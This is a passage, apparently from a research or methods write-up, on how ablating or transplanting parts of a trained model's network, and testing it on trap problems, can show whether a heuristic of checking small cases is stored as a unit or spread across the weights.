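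| A false small case in the written solution | The final answer often follows it | The same | The model rarely uses small cases, so there is little to alter |
| Removing the parts that matter most for fitting problems | The gain on fitting problems disappears, traps recover and other abilities survive | Other abilities suffer as well, or little changes | Scores fall on all kinds of problem |
| Copying those parts into a control copy | The control copy starts to check small cases | Nothing happens unless most of the changed weights move too | The control copy may improve, but not by checking small cases |

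Only removing or copying parts of a network can distinguish a stored unit from a distributed disposition. Removal is especially informative when the model is tested on traps, which are problems where the heuristic gives a wrong answer. Damage to a network usually lowers scores, so if removing a few parts makes a model better at traps, general damage is an unlikely explanation. The wrong answers that the heuristic predicts should also become rarer.

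Some outcomes would fit none of the columns. For example, the copies might improve on problems the heuristic fits and also avoid the traps, if the training solutions also taught them to test a pattern before trusting it. The experimenter could then train one set of copies on solutions that always extend the pattern after three cases, and another on solutions that first look for a reason why it should continue. If only the second set avoids the traps, and removing the same parts then stops both sets from trying small cases, the model learned the heuristic and the rule for when to trust it separately.
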